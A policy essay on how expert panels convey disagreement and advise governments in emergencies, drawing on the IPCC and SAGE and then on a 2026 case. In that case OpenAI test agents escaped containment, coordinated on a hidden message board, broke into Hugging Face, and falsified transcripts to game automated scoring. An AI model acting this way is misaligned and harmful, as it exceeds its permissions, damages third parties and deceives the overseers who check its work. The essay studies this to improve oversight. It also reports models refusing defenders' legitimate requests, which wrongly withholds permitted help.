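Authors also rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high. They base the rating on how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). A finding can therefore be "likely" with only medium confidence, meaning the authors put its chance at 66% or more but think new evidence could easily change their minds. If governments can't agree on a text, the IPCC's rules require it to explain their differing views and, on request, record them.

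The UN's AI panel uses "may" and "likely" without defining them, so adopting a scale like this would be an easy improvement. The panel should print the numbers beside the words, because the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading IPCC sentences tended to take "very likely" to mean well below 90%. Even a well-understood scale leaves out a lot. "Low agreement" could mean that one field disagrees with the other two or that every field is split down the middle, and a minister might respond quite differently to each.

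In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that the IPCC's search for agreement led it to understate extreme outcomes. Their main example was sea level. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but those figures left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. Scientists had seen glaciers speed up, but their models couldn't yet reproduce it, so the IPCC had no agreed number to include. The report stated that larger rises couldn't be ruled out, but an engineer designing a sea wall was likely to remember the upper figure of 59 centimetres.

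Oppenheimer and colleagues accepted that consensus was valuable when the IPCC needed to establish that people were warming the climate. Once governments believed this, they also needed to know about the possibilities that a consensus tends to leave out. The researchers recommended giving more weight to evidence from outside the main models, such as observations and data on the distant past, and using structured elicitation to show the range of experts' judgements.

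The IPCC has since moved in this direction. In its 2021 report, it gave a likely range for sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that it couldn't rule out a rise approaching two metres, a projection in which it had low confidence. This lets a planner use the likely range when designing a car park but allow for two metres when designing a nuclear power station.

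Several AI risks resemble the ice sheets in 2007. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that AI is lowering the expertise people need to develop biological agents, but that the chance of a deliberately created pandemic is still "poorly understood". That is honest, but a health ministry still has to decide how much to spend on protection, and it would help to know whether the panel members' estimates ranged from 0.1% to 1% or from 0.1% to 30%.

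### Stirling's case for plural advice

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues in *Keep it complex* (2010) that governments press experts for one definite answer, and that experts respond by treating every kind of doubt as a calculable risk. He reserves "risk" for cases where people know both what could happen and how probable it is, as with car accidents. "Uncertainty" means they know the possible outcomes but can't put reliable probabilities on them. "Ambiguity" means they disagree about what the outcomes are or which ones matter, and "ignorance" means there are outcomes nobody has thought of. Giving one number makes sense for risk but misleads people in the other three cases.

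Stirling wants advice to be "plural and conditional", meaning that experts should give several answers where the evidence allows several, and state the assumptions behind each. In the earlier hospital example, a panel could tell the minister to expect about four serious disruptions a year if AI mainly helps existing criminal groups, and about ten if it mainly brings in new ones. Both figures are definite enough to plan with. The minister can also see that he should find out how many new groups are appearing, which he wouldn't learn from a single estimate of "about seven".

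Conditional advice doesn't have to include every opinion. If police records showed hundreds of new groups, the panel could drop the lower figure and explain why. Koppl wanted competing teams to expose each other's mistakes, but a single panel can give conditional advice if its members write down their assumptions.

Stirling also argues that when experts issue a single conclusion, politicians can present a choice as if science had made it for them. But if the advice sets out several conclusions, they have to choose one and defend it. A minister may well choose whichever assumption is cheapest to act on, but if the panel has published its advice, other people can see that he chose the optimistic assumption and ask him why.

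### SAGE's consensus and its rivals

SAGE aimed to give ministers a "cross-disciplinary consensus view". Its minutes summarised the discussion without attributing opinions to individuals, and during 2020 it began to mark some conclusions as high, medium or low confidence. In the first months of the pandemic, ministers repeatedly told the public that they were "following the science". The phrase suggested that the scientific advice supported only one policy, although SAGE had not considered the economic costs. It also made the scientists look responsible for decisions that belonged to ministers.

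In May 2020 Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, launched Independent SAGE. He had complained that SAGE was too secretive, and the government had only just begun to name SAGE's members. The new group met in public online and made its own recommendations. That month it argued that 1 June was too early to begin reopening schools in England, and it later called for the near-elimination of the virus. It was hard to dismiss as a fringe group because several of its members were distinguished scientists and Michie belonged to both groups. But the public now had two bodies with nearly the same name and no document that compared their reasoning.

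On 20 September 2020, the prime minister heard from a small group of scientists, some of whom, including the Oxford epidemiologist Sunetra Gupta, opposed new lockdowns. The next day, SAGE advised ministers to consider several measures at once, including a short lockdown. The government adopted only some of them, and the public didn't see the advice until three weeks later. SAGE's consensus statement therefore didn't shield ministers from disagreement, which they heard in a separate meeting where most of SAGE's experts couldn't respond.

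Two weeks later Gupta, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford published the Great Barrington Declaration. It proposed that people at low risk should live normally and build up immunity through infection, while society protected the old and the ill. Anyone could sign it online, and some people used invented names. In mid-October another group of researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum. It called reaching herd immunity through infection "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". It also argued that the vulnerable part of the population was too large to isolate, and that immunity after infection might not last.

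The John Snow Memorandum made a stronger case than the Great Barrington Declaration. Many vulnerable people live with younger relatives or depend on carers who travel by bus, and the declaration gave little detail on how to protect them. Britain also began vaccinating people on 8 December 2020, so anyone who caught the virus in October to build up immunity would have taken a risk they could have reduced by waiting a short time. But newspapers could present the documents as two equal sides, and readers could learn very little about the state of the evidence from the number of signatures on each.

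A minority statement from SAGE wouldn't have solved this, because Gupta wasn't a member. SAGE could instead have published a page on the proposal to shield the vulnerable, explaining the assumptions it depended on and why most epidemiologists thought they were false. Some people would still have preferred the declaration, but journalists would have had something better to report than competing petitions.

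### The case for one voice

Ministers have good reasons to want a single answer. A minister with 20 minutes before a cabinet meeting can't judge between two epidemic models, and if the experts won't combine them, a political adviser who understands them even less will. Having to agree also makes panel members argue with each other. If they can always write a separate statement, some may stop trying to understand their colleagues.

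Published dissent is also easy to exploit. A company that wants to avoid a safety rule can quote a single dissenting panel member to claim that "scientists are divided". If 14 members support a conclusion and one opposes it, a broadcaster may invite one person from each side, and viewers will see an even split. A lone member can also threaten to dissent to win a concession, which makes the text vaguer than if the panel had not allowed dissent.

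These are strong arguments for stating clearly what most of the panel thinks, but they don't justify hiding how many members think otherwise. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set interest rates by majority vote, publishes its decision and how each member voted on the same day. The comparison is imperfect because the committee takes decisions and an expert panel doesn't, but it shows that an institution can give a usable answer while revealing a 5–4 split.

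Some researchers think AI policy suffers from too little consensus. In *NeurIPS Should Lead Scientific Consensus on AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who also helped write the 2026 AI Safety Report, argues that several institutions produce evidence and a few now synthesise it, but none has the job of forming a scientific consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS, the machine learning conference, do this, starting with pilot projects that draw on the IPCC's experience. He rejects the objection that AI researchers disagree too much for it to work.

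Bommasani may be right about questions that belong to machine learning, such as whether a particular test can detect a dangerous ability. A regulator would benefit from knowing that 90% of specialists consider a test unsound. But policy questions also need security researchers and social scientists, and relatively few of them attend NeurIPS. A consensus on jobs or cyberattacks from a machine learning conference would be the view of one field, and governments might easily mistake it for the view of scientists in general. Field's survey, which drew largely on NeurIPS authors, also found two quite different views of AI within that community. The conference would do more good by publishing how its members' opinions divide than by negotiating a joint statement.

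### Tools for showing disagreement

A panel can state its main conclusion in one voice and still show where its members differ. It has four main tools for this, and each can go wrong:

| Tool | What the health minister would read | What it does well | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges by field | "Security researchers put the chance of an outage at 20–40%, machine learning researchers at 2–8%" | Shows the size of the disagreement at a glance | Suggests that each field has one view, and gives no reasons |
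| Minority statement | "Two of the 15 members think the risk is much lower, because most criminals won't change methods that already work" | Shows how many disagree, and lets them make their own case | Lets opponents of a policy quote the two and ignore the 13 |
| Stated reasons for disagreement | "The groups differ because one expects tests on undefended networks to predict real attacks" | Tells the minister what the argument is about | May give the wrong reason if the panel guesses |
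| What evidence would settle it | "A test on a defended copy of a hospital network would show which group is closer" | Gives the government something to do | Can become an excuse to wait, and doesn't work for disputes about values |

The stated reasons are the most useful of these for most questions, because the minister can act on them and they are hard to quote out of context. Ranges by field take little extra work if the panel has already collected its members' estimates. A note on evidence should give a cost and a date. If a test would take three months, the government might reasonably wait for the result, but if it would take five years, the minister has to decide without it.

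Minority statements need rules because they are the easiest of the four to abuse. Only panel members should be able to write them, so a petition with thousands of signatures doesn't qualify. A single member should be enough to issue one. If the panel required three, two security researchers who thought their colleagues had misunderstood an attack would have no way to tell the minister. A statement should identify the sentence it disputes, give evidence and fit on one page, and the majority should have the same space to reply. The panel should print the number of members on each side next to the disputed conclusion, where journalists are likely to see it.

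A short section on arguments the members considered and rejected would be more useful than leaving out views held only outside the panel. It should cover views with serious evidence or wide influence and explain what is wrong with them. An AI panel might include the claim that progress has already stopped, if its members thought it false.

Before publishing, a panel can also check whether its wording hides a disagreement. The secretariat takes the most important sentence in the summary, such as "AI may significantly increase the risk to hospitals", and privately asks each member what number they think it stands for. If the answers range from 5% to 80%, the members still disagree about the risk, and the drafter should rewrite the sentence.

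## Preparing a panel to advise in an AI emergency

A panel that writes annual reports is too slow to advise in an emergency. The UN's scientific panel isn't due to publish its next annual report until May 2027. It can publish shorter briefs, but its brief on the intrusion into Hugging Face came out in September 2026, about two months after the event. In a paper for the think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect international forums that work by consensus to be too slow for any AI emergency.

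An assessment panel also depends on published research, and there is none about an emergency in its first days. The panel's members may not have clearance to read intelligence. The panel makes no recommendations, but a minister who has one day to decide whether to order a company to switch off a model will want to hear the arguments for and against.

### How the UK activates SAGE

SAGE has no permanent members, so its organisers can choose participants to suit each emergency. Under the UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), the prime minister's office consults the Cabinet Office and the department leading the response, then decides whether to activate COBR, the emergency committee. Only COBR can activate SAGE, but the government's chief scientific adviser can call a "precautionary SAGE" if a risk is growing and COBR hasn't yet met.

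The chief scientific adviser usually chairs SAGE, and the chief medical officer may co-chair it in a health emergency. For risks the government has foreseen, the lead department and the Government Office for Science should consider likely participants in advance. For unforeseen risks, the secretariat has to find them. In both cases, the secretariat should pick the most appropriate experts rather than the most accessible ones. This is hard to do in a hurry, as SAGE's reliance on personal networks in 2020 showed.

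At least one SAGE representative attends COBR to explain the science. When ministers are present, this is usually the chief scientific adviser, who must also be able to explain the views of specialists in other fields. The advice should cover how many of the experts agree, why the others don't, and how uncertain they all are. SAGE can also write papers on the scientific pros and cons of each option. A separate team of officials combines SAGE's advice with legal advice and intelligence.

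The UK Government expects SAGE to publish most of its papers, but a sub-group with security clearance can work in secret if necessary. When an emergency involves intelligence, the cleared participants agree with intelligence officials on what they can tell the rest.

An annex to the guidance lists whom to ask about floods, food safety, animal disease, chemical attacks and much else, but has no entry for AI or cyberattacks.

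### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
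|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to one of the tests, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a shared software service, and took it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents got back onto the internet |
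| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published their reports |

There seems to be no public record of any government asking an expert panel for advice during these weeks, though governments may have taken advice privately. In its account of the response, OpenAI names outside advisers including lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research, but no government body. The non-profit Cloud Security Alliance wrote advice for other organisations with input from Hugging Face and several hundred security officers, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites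 open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

Members of Congress acted a month before METR's findings came out. Within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, they had introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their autonomous systems, as TechTarget's *OpenAI models escape containment, hack Hugging Face* reports.

A precautionary meeting could have helped. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. A panel that met the next day could have asked every large AI developer to check whether the agents were its own. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Its agents kept breaking into its internal systems until 19 July, so finding them even a day earlier would have been useful.

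### How far the pandemic model fits

An AI emergency can grow as quickly as an epidemic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message. By 13 July about 1,200 had used it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The number grew partly because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. This part of the growth differs from an epidemic because OpenAI could have stopped it by launching no more agents.

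Delay did harm in both cases. Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's on-call team let the test continue. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

The early information was also poor. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents mostly seemed to be trying to find out how the automated scoring worked. In its August account, OpenAI gave weight to both explanations. A panel advising ministers in July would have had only the first explanation, and might have told other companies only to hide their answer keys.

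The biggest difference from a pandemic is that companies hold most of the evidence. In 2020 SAGE's modellers had several sources of data that didn't depend on any company's cooperation. No agreed system counts break-ins by AI agents, so a panel couldn't tell whether an incident was isolated or one of many. In July, Hugging Face had records of the intrusion and OpenAI had records of its agents. The two companies confirmed the connection by comparing their findings, including stolen login details that appeared in both investigations. An outside panel with access to only one company's records could easily have missed the connection.

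The cause of an AI emergency may also react to the response, whereas a virus can evolve but can't learn from SAGE's minutes. A criminal who learns from published advice which weakness the government is about to fix can exploit it sooner or switch to another. AI agents can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that, to mislead the scorer, agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. In an emergency, investigators would have to check the records before relying on them.

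Some of the best-informed people may work for the company that caused the emergency. The panel can treat them as witnesses, as it would in normal times, but it will depend on them much more because it won't have time to get their information elsewhere.

### What each field could have contributed

The panel would have needed machine learning researchers to explain why the agents behaved as they did and whether other models might do the same. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to customers. OpenAI says the public version has safeguards that the tested version lacked. The minister would have wanted someone outside OpenAI to check whether those safeguards were enough.

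The urgent security questions were whether the agents had left Hugging Face's systems, what they had taken and who else was at risk. By 28 July OpenAI had found that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Security researchers could have told the owners of similar services what to look for.

Social scientists could have studied why the warnings had so little effect. People at OpenAI noticed the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it. A researcher who studies organisations would ask whether the on-call staff had the authority to stop a test, and whether stopping one would have got them into trouble. An economist would have had less to do, because the model mainly responsible was never on sale and OpenAI could shut it down without affecting customers. But if hospitals and banks relied on a model, the minister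 would need to know what shutting it down would cost them. Under SAGE's arrangements, the Treasury works that out, but an AI panel should include an economist.

The investigation that followed didn't cover these fields equally. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's security findings. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood studied the agents' behaviour, but their scope excluded how OpenAI had investigated the incident and what it planned to change. The main question for social science is how OpenAI handled the early warnings, and OpenAI, which has the most to lose from the answer, is reviewing that itself.

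A government panel shouldn't have to depend on a company's invitation to investigate, the way METR did at OpenAI. METR discloses that its team spent six days there, starting on 29 July, and took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which was worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the team could examine and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the text.

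### Whether AI institutes should take charge

In their March 2026 paper, written before the intrusion, Wilkinson and colleagues argue that countries are unlikely to agree on strong international rules for AI until a crisis forces them to, and that governments should prepare for that moment. They conclude from the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and Covid-19 that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions.

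Wilkinson and colleagues would give the national AI safety and security institutes a formal role in crises, with the money to carry it out. These institutes already test models together, and their agreements with leading companies give them access that other public bodies lack. They also want the institutes' international network to host teams of experts who could help diagnose and contain an emergency in any participating country. Governments should also have emergency powers to demand data and temporarily restrict AI systems. Conditions agreed in advance would activate these powers, so officials wouldn't lose days arguing over whether the situation counted as an emergency.

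The intrusion strengthens the case for clear conditions. If companies had been required to report any agent that reached the internet without permission, an institute could have known about the problem in late May. But such a broad rule would also produce many reports of trivial faults, and staff who receive 50 of those a week may overlook a serious one.

Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating authority in the institutes has risks. Other agencies may claim the same job, and the institutes need political legitimacy and secure funding. Emergency powers also need court-imposed limits and public scrutiny to prevent misuse. The US institute has already stopped publishing its research, so governments can't count on even an existing body to keep doing its work.

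Another reason for caution is that an institute that tested a model before its release might have to investigate why it had missed the fault. If it relies on companies' goodwill for access, it may hesitate to criticise them, as METR's admission suggests. Koppl's worry about a single source of advice also applies. That worry is stronger if the institute can restrict AI systems, because it would then be judging the evidence for its own decisions.

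Dividing the work would avoid much of this. The UK Health Security Agency already runs a service that gives immediate scientific advice, before SAGE has met, when the public may have been exposed to an unknown chemical, germ or source of radiation. An AI institute could give similar advice in the first hours of an AI emergency and collect the evidence. A mixed panel under the chief scientific adviser would then question the institute's conclusions, and ministers would decide what to do.

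### A checklist for conveners

A government should have four things ready before an emergency:

1. **A cleared list of experts by field.** It should record each person's phone number, company ties and security clearance. Suppose the panel needs two people from a field, and each has a 50% chance of being free at a day's notice. With eight names, the chance of getting at least two is about 96%. If a quarter of the machine learning researchers also have ties to the company involved, that list needs 12 names to do as well. Security researchers may be harder to get than this suggests, because their employers will need them at the same time.

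2. **Agreed access to company data.** The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need: to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Companies should agree to this in advance, with a named contact and a deadline in hours, and the law should allow the government to insist. The panel also needs AI tools that will work on an attack. Leading Western commercial models refused to help Hugging Face reconstruct the intrusion because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Help Net Security. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model on its own computers.

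3. **Rules for publishing advice.** The panel should publish its advice and its members' interests within a fixed time, such as a week. It can hold back details that would help an attacker until someone has fixed the weakness, but it should say that it has done so and whether the missing details affect its conclusions. A company may ask for redactions, but the chair should decide.

4. **A rehearsal.** The real chair, secretariat, company contacts and a minister should take part at least once a year. They could start with only what the public knew on 16 July 2026, then receive company records in pieces, some of them falsified. The organisers should time how long it takes to get two people from each field on a call, and note whether anyone asks if the agents are still active.
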